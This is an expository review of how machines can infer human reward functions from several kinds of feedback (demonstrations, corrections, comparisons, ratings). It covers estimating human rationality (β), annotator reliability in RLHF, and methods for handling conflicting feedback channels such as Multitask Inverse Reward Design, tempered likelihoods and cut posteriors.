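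Their results suggest that no single order of feedback is best for every task. When the robot had to push a box past hazards, it learned faster if demonstrations came before corrections. But it did better with corrections first in a task where it had to avoid vases and some damage was inevitable.

Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous, if that environment never brings out some of the differences that matter in others. For example, the coffee robot can't learn what its owner thinks about marks on rugs in a room without a rug. Their teaching program therefore chooses environments as well as feedback. On small grids, its choices reduced regret in new environments to zero with every kind of feedback.

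The environment also affected which kind of feedback worked best. When the researchers instead spread feedback evenly over grids with lava, stop signals worked better than comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, while two randomly chosen routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

Larian and colleagues assume a teacher who never errs, so a single mistake by a real person could permanently exclude the true reward function. Selecting feedback carefully may raise this risk, because the program picks the feedback that rules out the most reward functions. Larian and colleagues leave noisy feedback to future work, so their finding that demonstrations are best when feedback is scarce applies only to very reliable people.

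### When chosen questions bias the result

If the human model is right, the choice of questions affects only how fast the learner approaches the true reward function, but if the model is wrong, it can also affect which reward function the learner settles on. With plenty of data, the learner settles on the reward function that minimises the sum of nᵢ × KL over the channels, where nᵢ is the amount of data from channel i. A learner that chooses its own questions also chooses the nᵢ.

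*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a learner that assumes a straight line through zero when the true curve is y = x². If the learner measures evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 0.75. But the most informative place to measure the slope of such a line is as far from zero as possible, so a learner that chooses the most informative measurements measures only at x = 1 and settles on a slope of 1. This makes its average squared error over the whole range 2.7 times as large. A learner that correctly assumed a curve of the form y = bx² could measure only at x = 1 and still get the right answer.

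Sloman and colleagues found that this bias grew as the model got worse and shrank when the learner assumed noisier data, both for polynomial models and in a simulated experiment on learning people's preferences. Assuming noisier data corresponds to assuming a lower β, so a lower β may reduce the effect of a wrong human model on the choice of questions as well as on the interpretation of answers.

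Other researchers change the rule for selecting questions. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, show that a learner's error comes partly from its wrong model and partly from limited data, and that the two parts can reinforce or offset each other. Their rule favours questions that resemble the situations the learner will face later and that push its estimates against the model's error. In their experiments, this rule did better than choosing questions for information alone. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats the choice of question as a worst-case problem and derives a more cautious measure of information gain.

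*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the feedback that would help most if the person gave the least helpful answer. This protects the learner from unhelpful answers but not from a wrong human model. Each piece of feedback comes with an assumption about the person who gives it, for example that they act optimally, and the method takes that assumption as true. Under the method's definitions, more feedback never increases the learner's worst-case error, but this guarantee can fail if the learner misreads a single demonstration.

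## Can the machine learn how reliable each kind of feedback is?

If the learner knew a person's real β in every channel, it could ask for the right kind of feedback and give each answer the right weight. Calibration is an attempt to measure β beforehand. The designer gives the person a goal that the learner already knows, such as a list of points for crossing each colour on a grid, and asks them to give feedback as if that goal were their own. The learner can then measure how far the feedback falls short of the goal.

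### Fitting β to a known goal

Ghosal and colleagues fit a separate β for each channel by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the β that makes the person's feedback most probable. With r′ for the known reward function and cᵢ for the person's choices, this is the β that maximises

Σ [β r′(cᵢ) − log Σ exp(β r′(c))]

The outer sum runs over the pieces of feedback, and the inner sum runs over the options in each choice set. At the best-fitting β, the total reward predicted by the Boltzmann formula equals the total reward the person's choices earned. If the coffee robot's owner compares 20 pairs of routes that differ by 1 point and picks the better one 15 times, the fitted β is the natural logarithm of 15/5, or about 1.1.

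Ghosal and colleagues simulated people giving five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions. When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann formula, the fitted β was off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average. The fit can't be that precise for everybody, because with 20 comparisons, even the most informative pairs of options leave a standard error of about a third of β. A β of 1 could easily be estimated as 0.7 or 1.4. These errors are still small compared with the tenfold errors that a default value can cause.

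Easy questions are a bigger problem. If the options differ by 3 points, a person with a β of 1 has a 38% chance of answering all 20 questions correctly, and the fitted β is then infinite. Since overestimates do the most harm, it makes sense to cap the estimate or start from a prior that favours moderate values.

### Calibrating people who have a bias

Ghosal and colleagues also ran the calibration on simulated people whose mistakes weren't just random. Some were short-sighted and discounted later rewards too heavily. Others fixated on extremes and cared more about a route's best moment than its total reward. A third group was optimistic or pessimistic and overrated the chance of good or bad outcomes. All of them also made random errors with a β of 1, so a learner using the default β of 1 was wrong only about the bias.

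For demonstrations, the fitted β lowered regret when people were short-sighted and when they fixated on extremes. When people had both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a learner that knew the biases exactly, on a scale where random movement scores 1. The standard errors are around 0.1, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Fitting β didn't help when people were optimistic. When short-sighted people gave other kinds of feedback, it helped with comparisons but made no significant difference with stops.

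Fitting β treats a bias as carelessness, so it works only if the person looks about equally careless whatever their goal. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by fitting β with unlimited data under many reward functions. For short-sighted people, the fitted β hardly changed between reward functions. For optimists it varied much more, so a β measured on four known goals may not suit a fifth. Strong optimism also produced behaviour that no reward function could explain well at any β.

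A learner can have a stable β and a good fit and still fail. With a discount factor of 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for only a hundredth of its value, so people behave in much the same way whatever rewards lie further off. The Boltzmann formula fitted this behaviour closely, but it fitted about equally well under every candidate reward function, so the learner couldn't pick out the true one. A learner with the correct model of the bias had lower regret, so the behaviour did contain some information about the reward.

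Calibration can waste information in this way whenever it treats a pattern as noise. Chan and colleagues give an example with two rewards near a hole in the ice. A rational person steps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so a learner can't infer anything about the rewards from that step. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward. A learner that models optimism can therefore infer which reward is larger, while one that fits β infers only that the person is bad at avoiding holes.

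### Pretending to have a goal

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the designer can "incept" a goal into somebody's head. They point to a driving simulator where this kind of calibration worked, but expect it to be difficult elsewhere. Their study with seven people doesn't show whether β carries over from a pretend goal to what people really want, because the researchers assigned all five reward functions. It tested only whether β carries over from one pretend goal to another.

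A β calibrated in an exercise with pretend points may not carry over to real choices. The owner may mind marks on a real rug three times as much as the points suggest, and their real choices will then look three times as reliable. This is fairly harmless for fusion, as in the example with safety and speed, because it changes every β by the same factor. The error is more serious if people find it harder to pretend in one channel than in another. They can easily consult a list of points while they compare two drawings, but not while they steer a robot. Calibration would then underestimate β for demonstrations only, which would distort the ratio between the βs.

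Questions with a correct answer avoid the need to pretend. Companies that pay people to label data often mix in some of these. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies such questions and includes a model in which an annotator's commitment plays the role of β, from 0 for random answers to 1 for full commitment. But the questions have to be clear-cut. One large dataset of judgements about which of two faces is older used pairs with a large age gap to remove unreliable workers. Such pairs expose workers who click at random, but hardly distinguish careful workers from fairly careful ones.

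### Can the learner do without calibration?

The learner could instead try to infer both β and the reward function from ordinary feedback. This can't work with one person and one channel, because raising β has the same effect on the person's choices as scaling up the rewards. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for comparisons.

With two channels, the learner can find the ratio of their βs if both cover the same trade-off. Suppose people choose between a safer and a faster route, and the safer one is better by an unknown amount Δ. They pick it 73.1% of the time in channel A and 56.2% of the time in channel B. The logarithm of the odds is βΔ in each channel, so dividing one by the other removes Δ:

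β_B / β_A = ln(0.562 / 0.438) / ln(0.731 / 0.269) = 0.25 / 1.00 = 0.25

The learner can now set β_A to 1 and β_B to 0.25, and measure all rewards in the resulting unit. One shared trade-off is enough to interpret everything else in channel B, including features that channel A never covers. If the channels share no trade-off, each has its own unknown rewards, and any ratio of β_A to β_B fits the data.

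Estimating the ratio takes a lot of feedback. With 100 answers in each channel, the estimate's standard error is about 0.21, almost as large as the ratio, and with 1,000 it is still 0.07. The trade-off also has to matter to people, because if Δ is zero, both shares are 50% and the ratio is undefined.

The calculation assumes that people want the same thing in both channels and that only their error rate differs. If people in a hurry also pay less attention to safety in particular, the estimate of β_B will partly reflect that neglect. A second trade-off that appears in both channels provides a check, because it should give the same ratio. But the ratios may still agree if a false belief shifts both channels equally.

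### Behaviour alone can't separate goals from biases

A learner that allows for any kind of bias faces a more basic obstacle. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into actions with all the person's biases. The person's behaviour is p(R). They assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation can't help.

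Even then, every reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and produces what the person does. Without assumptions about the planner, the learner can't rule out a regret of at least half the worst possible.

Scientists usually deal with such absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and show that this doesn't help. Any pair that explains the behaviour also generates it, since running the planner on the reward function produces the person's actions. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some bad explanations add almost nothing to it:

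- The person wants nothing, and their planner just produces these actions.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and always picks the worst action.

Reversing both the goals and the planning in the true explanation gives another that fits the behaviour equally well. If the coffee robot's owner is careful about the rug and plans fairly well, someone who loves marks on it and plans fairly badly, in exactly the opposite way, would act identically. Describing this second person takes only a few extra symbols. The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry, because changing the sign of both β and r leaves their product unchanged. Researchers usually rule out the reversed explanation by assuming that β is positive, which is an assumption about people that no amount of behaviour can confirm.

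These results hold for any reasonable programming language, although somebody could contrive one in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify, among other things, how strong each bias is, for example why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if this argument is wrong and the absurd explanations turn out to be complex, simplicity still fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

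In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has an even better hand. The call fits both goals. People would try to find out which goal she has by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but that relies on ideas about how people normally pursue money or love. Armstrong and Mindermann call these ideas normative assumptions. Since people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, they must share many such assumptions, and the learner needs some too.

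### Learning biases from data

Calibration supplies one of these assumptions by telling the learner what the person wants in some tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use known goals to learn a person's whole way of planning instead of a single β. They assume that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They train a neural network to imitate how the person gets from rewards to actions, then use it to find the rewards that would explain new behaviour. A second version has no known goals. It assumes that the person plans close to perfectly, and starts from a network that does the same.

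They tested both on random grids with 8,000 sets of simulated behaviour. For the first version, 7,000 of these came with known rewards. The behaviour came from twelve kinds of simulated people, including short-sighted, overconfident and time-inconsistent ones. Six of the twelve kinds had Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much of the best possible reward a robot earned by acting on the inferred rewards.

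| How the learner models the person | Average over all twelve | Optimal person | Boltzmann person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal behaviour | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann behaviour | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Network, learns from known goals | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Network, starts near optimal and then learns | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Exact planning, assumes optimal behaviour | 72% | 98% | 9% |
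| Network, learns with no starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Learning the biases beat assuming a fixed model. But the network plans only approximately, and Shah and colleagues conclude that this loses more than learning the biases gains. That holds for most of the people without noise. Exact planning earned 96% to 99% with four of the five noise-free biased types, even though it ignored their biases. It did far worse with noisy people, earning 9% with ordinary Boltzmann behaviour. In these tasks, a wrong assumption about noise often did much more harm than a wrong assumption about bias, so a good estimate of β looks worthwhile even for people who also have biases.

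The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The network without a starting point predicted people's moves on new grids better than any other version. For the optimal person, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 60% to 64% for the other networks. But the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Milli and Dragan found a less extreme case of better prediction with worse inference with teachers.

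### Learning false beliefs along with the reward

A less ambitious approach fixes how people plan and infers only what they believe. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, apply this to ratings of a robot's behaviour. They assume that a person works out what the robot ought to do, given what they want and what they think the robot's actions lead to, and rates the robot by how well it matches:

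expected rating = highest rating × (π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person would expect action a in state s. It depends on the reward weights and the person's beliefs, and the learner adjusts its estimates of both together until the predicted ratings match the real ones.

In a simulated grid, people believed that the robot's "up" command moved it down and its "down" command moved it up. A learner that assumed their beliefs were correct inferred nearly the opposite of the true rewards. When the learner also inferred their beliefs, the distance between the inferred and true rewards fell from 26.7 to 12.2.

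Gong and Zhang then showed people a robot that fetches coffee and can carry an umbrella in the rain, at the risk of spilling the coffee. One group saw a wheeled robot and the other a humanoid, with 12 usable participants in each. The humanoid was less likely to spill, but the people who saw it rated spilling as more likely than the other group did (3.6 against 2.9 on a five-point scale). They also said they cared more about the robot getting wet (3.7 against 2.8). From ratings of seven demonstrations, the method correctly inferred which group cared more, while the version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred the opposite. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison between two small groups.

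Gong and Zhang reply to Armstrong and Mindermann that the impossibility result applies only when the planner is unknown. They accept that other ambiguities remain. If the coffee robot's owner gives a low rating to the route across the rug, the owner may mind the marks or may expect the robot to tip over on the edge. Ratings of other routes, such as one across a cheap doormat with the same raised edge, can distinguish these explanations, but only if the owner plans and rates as the formula assumes. When that assumption holds, the method addresses an error that adding more kinds of feedback can't fix, such as the false beliefs about slippery ground that shifted three kinds of feedback in the trial by Shaheen and colleagues.

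### Reliability scores for annotators

Developers of language models collect comparisons from many people, called annotators, who differ in care and knowledge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard reward model, which doesn't account for which annotator made each comparison. Dawid and Skene provided a remedy in 1979 by showing how to estimate annotators' reliability from repeated labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) applies the same idea to language models used as judges.

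Shejole and colleagues give each annotator their own β, from −1 for somebody who reliably picks the worse option to 1 for a good judge. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards and the βs, and doesn't need questions with known answers. It works because annotators judge overlapping sets of items, which serves the same purpose as a trade-off shared by two channels. On 250,000 judgements of which face is older, it ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for a model that treats all annotators alike. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, it ordered 69.6% correctly, compared with 68.0%.

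The gain on faces was probably small because the dataset's creators had already removed unreliable workers. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, the methods that estimate reliability still performed well, while the simple model got much worse. With few comparisons per person, the estimates of β became less accurate and these methods lost some of their advantage.

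A single β can't describe an annotator who calls everything a tie. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead estimates a table for each annotator, with the probability of each answer (first better, second better or tie) for each true preference. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let β depend on facts about the annotator or the situation, such as age or education:

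β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ · ψ(x)

In this more flexible model, the learner estimates γ and the rewards together, but the designer must still fix ψ₀ in advance. Otherwise, the learner again couldn't tell a higher β from larger rewards. The same problem returns if the learned part of the model can reproduce ψ₀.

All of these methods judge annotators largely by whether they agree with each other. If three in four share a bias, the fourth appears to be giving wrong answers on purpose. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* tests this situation with three biased answers for every unbiased one. A fixed β gives all four answers the same weight, so the biased side wins. The learner reaches the right conclusion only if an unbiased answer gets more than three times the β of a biased one. The trained model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time when the language-model judge set β and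 about 1.7% of the time with fixed βs, compared with 42.4% before this training.

This success depended on how well the judge recognised each type of bias. For the 21 types it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four types it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most 1 point. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, because for some biases it consistently picked the wrong answer as the biased one. These examples serve as a small calibration set that determines the sign, which can't be determined from behaviour alone. The paper acknowledges that letting a language model decide which of people's stated preferences to discount risks being paternalistic.

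*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes have no preference and produce an answer only because somebody asked, and that researchers lack tools for telling when this happens. In the Boltzmann formula, a careless annotator (β near 0) and a careful one who has no preference (a reward difference near 0) both choose nearly at random. The learner can tell them apart only by looking at each person's answers to other questions. If those are consistent, a low β doesn't explain the random choices, and lowering β would make the learner discount good feedback.

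## What should the machine do when two kinds of feedback disagree?

It is rarely possible to be sure that a learner's models of human behaviour are right, but a contradiction between two kinds of feedback shows that at least one model is wrong. For Alice, who asks for avocado toast but keeps eating cake, Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the learner should widen its set of possible reward functions and find out more before it does anything it can't undo, rather than multiply the likelihoods or trust only one kind of feedback.

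AI systems already face such conflicts. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared two ways of telling an AI model what somebody wants: written instructions and examples of choices. The examples worked better, apparently because people struggled to put their preferences into words. When the two led to different decisions, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT 49%.

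Some conflicts come from how researchers measure a feature. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI answers with their ratings of 29,347 answers. People who said they valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it, but not to answers that scored higher on text-based measures of it. A learner that relied on the text-based measures would have found a conflict between stated values and ratings that didn't appear when the quality was measured by other people's perceptions.

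### What the wider set should contain

Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that the learner has already inferred one reward function from each channel, and that both are weighted sums of the same features. It must turn these two inputs into a set of reward functions with probabilities. They list four requirements:

- The set should include every reward function that takes each weight from one input or the other, because each channel may be right about different features.
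- It should include every trade-off between the two inputs.
- Where the inputs lead to the same behaviour, the reward functions in the set should lead to it too. In the strong form, this applies to each feature separately. If both inputs make a robot wash dishes with soap, the robot shouldn't have to ask about soap.
- The behaviours that the two inputs lead to should be about equally common in the set, so that the input with the larger numbers doesn't automatically win.

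An assistant that books flights illustrates the trade-offs. Alice can pay $1 for a 9-hour flight, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours or $9 for 1 hour. She says she wants the shortest flight, which suggests a reward function that subtracts 9 points per hour and 1 per dollar. Her past bookings suggest the reverse. The first reward function selects the $9 flight and the second the $1 flight, but if hours and dollars matter equally, the $2 flight is best. The assistant should therefore treat any of the four flights as possibly the best and ask Alice.

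A learner can't always respect what its inputs agree on and also allow for each being partly wrong. Suppose one input gives cake 3 points and toast none, the other gives toast 3 points and cake none, and both give pasta 1 point. A robot following either input wouldn't make pasta, so respecting their agreement means ruling pasta out. But if both 3-point scores are wrong and both zeros are right, cake and toast are worth nothing and pasta is the best choice.

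### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Their main method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviours instead of weights. To produce one reward function for the set, it takes three steps:

1. Draw a random proportion b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a batch of trajectories. Each one follows the first input with probability b and the second with probability 1 − b.
3. Find the single reward function that best explains the whole batch, as if one person following the Boltzmann formula had produced it.

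The learner repeats this with new values of b to build the set. If 70% of the simulated trajectories make toast and 30% make cake, it looks for a reward function that would lead somebody to make toast 70% of the time.

The third step finds a reward function that produces the same average features as the batch, such as the average number of cakes. Since the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, a robot that follows the new reward function earns

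true return = b × true return of input 1 + (1 − b) × true return of input 2

where b is now the share of the batch that came from the first input. The result always lies between the two returns, so no reward function in the set does worse than the worse input.

By the same formula, none of MIRD's reward functions does better than the better of its two inputs. If Alice loses 1 point for each dollar and each hour, the cheapest and the fastest flights both score −10 and the $2 flight scores −7. MIRD's reward functions lead almost entirely to a mixture of the cheapest and fastest flights, so each scores about 3 points less than the $2 flight.

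The reward functions can also be absurd. In an even mixture of the two inputs, Alice seems to take either the most expensive flight or the longest one and almost never the flights in between. With β = 1, the best explanation is that she gains about 2.3 points for each dollar she spends and each hour she flies. On these four flights, following that reward function is no worse than following one of the inputs. But if another route offers a $20 flight that takes 20 hours, the assistant will prefer it to all four.

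The guarantee therefore holds only in the environment where the learner simulated the behaviour. It also assumes that the robot acts with the same β as in the simulation, and that it follows one reward function from the set, not an average of several. If both inputs are bad, the result can be equally bad and still satisfy the guarantee.

### Cake, toast and pasta

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare MIRD with five simpler methods and a variant, MIRD-IF ("independent features"). The variant simulates behaviour under every combination of the two inputs' weights, not just under the inputs themselves.

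| Method | Covers all weight combinations | Covers trade-offs in between | When it respects agreement | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the inputs together | No | No | Both inputs lead to the same overall behaviour | No |
| Bell curve around their average | Yes | Yes | Never guaranteed | No |
| Random blends of the inputs | No | No | Both inputs lead to the same overall behaviour | Roughly |
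| Random blends of all weight combinations | Yes | Yes | Every combination leads to the same behaviour | Roughly |
| All weight combinations, equally likely | Yes | No | Every combination leads to the same behaviour | Yes |
| MIRD | No | No | Always, for each feature separately | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Every combination leads to the same behaviour | Yes |

They tested the methods in a simulated kitchen. A robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and none of these steps can be undone. To keep its options open, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

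Q(s, a) − λ × average of max(Qᵣ(s, wait) − Qᵣ(s, a), 0)

The average is over the reward functions r in the set. The penalty grows with how much reward would be lost under each r if the robot acted instead of waiting, and λ sets how cautious the robot is.

Given the cake, toast and pasta inputs above, the four methods that cover all weight combinations left the flour alone, because pasta might be best. MIRD and the random blends of the inputs made dough, after which only cake and toast are possible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count leaving the flour alone as correct when testing openness to weight combinations, and making dough as correct when testing respect for agreement. The experiment therefore shows that the methods have the properties in the table, but not which properties a robot should have.

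In another test, one input gave cake 1 point and the other gave it about 0.1, and neither gave points to anything else. The robot made the cake under every method except the bell curve. The bell curve's average for cake was about 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the robot didn't make the cake because this left a 22% chance that Alice dislikes it.

The last test gave toast 1 point in one input and cake between 0.01 and 0.7 points in the other. The robot should have made dough and then waited. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favour toast, but sometimes the robot did nothing. A batch that happened to contain only toast could make the learner infer that cake and dough were bad.

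This balance is useful because a wrong β can change the scale of one channel's reward. But MIRD-IF can still go wrong when the scales differ. Suppose the reward function inferred from one channel correctly matches the careful owner's for the coffee robot, with 1.5 points for coffee, −1 for the detour and −2 for marks, and the one inferred from the other channel has the same values multiplied by ten. Under either function, the robot should go round the rug. But MIRD-IF also includes the combination of 1.5 for coffee, −10 for the detour and −20 for marks, which makes stopping the best choice. The guarantee for MIRD doesn't cover such combinations, and their number doubles with every feature on which the inputs differ.

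These were all small tests with simulated robots, and the researchers wrote nearly all the inputs by hand. They didn't test whether a wider set leads to better questions, which is one of its main purposes.

### When both channels are wrong in the same way

MIRD keeps any conclusion that the two channels share, even if it is false. If the coffee robot's owner wrongly believes that marks wash out, every trajectory that MIRD simulates crosses the rug. A robot following any reward function in the set also crosses it, so the learner has no reason to ask about marking the rug. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that respecting agreement can cause trouble when both inputs agree on something undesirable.

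This is a serious weakness, because the trial with notices about slippery ground suggests that one false belief can distort several kinds of feedback. MIRD-IF doesn't solve the problem, because it takes the weight for marks from one channel or the other, and both weights are near zero. The bell curve would leave some probability that the owner minds marks, but the designer sets its width in advance, so it leaves the same doubt when both channels are right. That is why the robot wouldn't make the cake. To correct the error, the learner needs evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's belief, or the owner needs to see what happens when somebody washes a marked rug.

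### Giving a doubtful channel less weight

If the designer trusts channel A more than channel B, the learner can raise B's likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, which statisticians call tempering:

P(r | A, B) ∝ P(A | r) × P(B | r)^η × P(r)

At η = 1 this is ordinary fusion, and at η = 0 the learner ignores B. In the earlier example, the estimated penalty for a mark was 0 points from demonstrations and 10 from stop signals, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the effect of tempering the stop signals, and how much this worsens the estimate if neither channel was biased.

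| η | Inferred cost of a mark when the channels conflict | Average squared error if both channels are unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the designer doesn't know which channel to trust, the learner can temper both by raising their likelihoods to the same power, below 1. The estimate stays at 5 but becomes less certain. The power has to fall to about 0.077 before the 95% interval includes 0 and 10.

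More data cancels this extra uncertainty, but Jewson notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) that it generally doesn't correct a wrong model. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024), McLatchie, Fong and colleagues prove that in moderate to large samples, tempering the whole likelihood barely changes a model's predictions and doesn't repair their calibration.

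Tempering is also different from lowering β. For a choice c, the two give

tempered likelihood = exp(ηβ r(c)) / [Σ exp(β r(c′))]^η

likelihood with a lower β = exp(ηβ r(c)) / Σ exp(ηβ r(c′))

For a single comparison between options that differ by 1 point, tempering with η = 0.2 and multiplying β by 0.2 both reduce odds of 148 to 1 to 2.7 to 1. With plenty of data from one channel, however, only lowering β changes the best-fitting reward, so only that would correct the weight on speed in the earlier example of hasty answers.

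The learner can choose η from the data if it has a channel it trusts. Lin, Tarp and Evans (2023), in *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood*, combine a randomised drug trial with ordinary health records, which may be biased. They choose the η that gives the best predictions of trial results held out from fitting. In simulations with 500 trial patients and 1,000 records, η averaged 0.80 when the records were unbiased, 0.27 with moderate bias and 0.08 with strong bias. Compared with using the trial alone, the average squared error in the drug's estimated effect fell by 54%, 14% and 1% respectively. The method avoids most of the harm from biased records, but it loses some information when the records are unbiased, because η should then be 1.

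In reward learning, careful comparisons could serve as the trial and hasty ratings as the records. This wouldn't help with Alice, because if the learner picks the η that best predicts either her meals or her words, it will discount the other.

Without a trusted channel, η is hard to set. One proposal is to check whether the data look typical of what the fitted model would produce. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this check can't distinguish between values of η in the standard linear model with bell-curve errors. A learner that chooses its own questions must also set η before it has any answers, and *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) notes that very few methods exist for doing this.

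### Stopping one channel from updating another

A cut posterior lets a doubtful channel teach the learner some things but not others. Let θ₁ be what a mark costs, which both demonstrations and ratings bear on, and let θ₂ be how strict the owner is when giving ratings. The learner uses

P_cut(θ₁, θ₂) = P(θ₁ | demonstrations) × P(θ₂ | ratings, θ₁)

The learner can use the ratings to work out how strict the owner would have to be for each possible cost of a mark, but the ratings can't change its beliefs about the cost. Its uncertainty about the cost therefore makes its estimate of strictness uncertain too.

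*Variational inference for cutting feedback in misspecified models* (2021) applies a cut to the example with 100 good measurements and 1,000 biased ones, and gets a more reasonable estimate than the joint model does. But if the 1,000 measurements had been unbiased and equally precise, the cut would have made the variance of the estimate 11 times as large. In *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, Frazier and Nott (2023) prove more generally that if the trusted module is right, the cut removes the bias in the estimate of the shared unknown, but the estimate varies at least as much as the joint model's.

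*Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) proposed a compromise that lets a limited amount of information through. In Frazier and Nott's version, the learner gives the full posterior a weight of ω and the cut posterior a weight of 1 − ω. For a single unknown, their simulation uses

ω = min(1, (variance of cut − variance of full) / (mean of cut − mean of full)²)

In the rug example, the cut posterior, which uses only the demonstrations, has mean 0 and variance 1, and the full posterior has mean 5 and variance 0.5. This gives ω = 0.5 / 25 = 0.02, so the learner almost ignores the stop signals. If the stop signals had indicated a cost of 2 instead of 10, ω would be 0.5. For a cost of 1.4 or less, ω would be 1, which is ordinary fusion. In Frazier and Nott's simulations, the compromise had a lower average squared error than the cut at every level of bias they tried, although the advantage almost disappeared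 for one unknown at the highest level.

A cut is useful only if the doubtful channel provides information that the other channel doesn't. If stop signals depend only on how bad a mark is, cutting them off means ignoring them. A cut also leaves errors in whatever only the doubtful channel covers, such as the weight on speed in the earlier example. Like tempering one channel, it requires the designer to say which channel is right, so cutting off Alice's words means deciding that she wants cake.

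### Detecting a conflict

Before choosing a remedy, the learner can test whether the channels disagree by more than chance would explain. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2013) does this by splitting a shared unknown in two. Each source gets its own copy, and the learner calculates the posterior probability P that the first copy minus the second is zero or less. The conflict p-value is

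p = 2 × min(P, 1 − P)

For demonstrations at 0 and stop signals at 10, p is about 1.5 in a trillion. Smaller conflicts are much harder to detect. A bias of 2 in the stop signals is enough to make fusion harmful, but a test at the 5% level detects it only 29% of the time. Lin and colleagues criticise methods that combine two sources whenever such a test detects no difference, because the test rarely detects one when there is little trusted data.

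A low p-value also gives little information about what kind of error caused the conflict. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) adds a parameter to the model to represent a particular kind of error, then tests whether changing it from its usual value would fit the data better. The paper detects inconsistent sources in simulations and applies the method to a model of influenza severity. In reward learning, the added parameter might represent a constant bias in ratings.

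Robots can also look for signs of error within a single kind of feedback. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a robot arm that learns less from a push or demonstration when none of its candidate reward functions explains it well. But the robot can't tell whether the candidates or its model of the human is wrong. With a rich enough set of candidates, one may fit the feedback even though all of them are wrong.

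If the disagreement is about a fact, the machine can sometimes settle it by checking. In *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), an agent treats a user's correction as a hypothesis until observations confirm or contradict it, or until the agent actively checks it. A machine could test Alice's claim that the cake is in the fridge this way, but it couldn't find out whether she would rather eat toast by observing the kitchen.

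### Have reward learners adopted these methods?

No reward-learning paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to use tempered likelihoods or cut posteriors to combine kinds of human feedback, or a formal test to detect conflict between them. The methods of Baur and colleagues and Metz and colleagues use none of these. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) lists applications of cut posteriors in drug modelling, air pollution, causal inference and archaeology, but none in reward learning. The closest use of tempering may be in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026), where a program searching for the best option tempers its model to avoid overconfidence when choosing what to try next.

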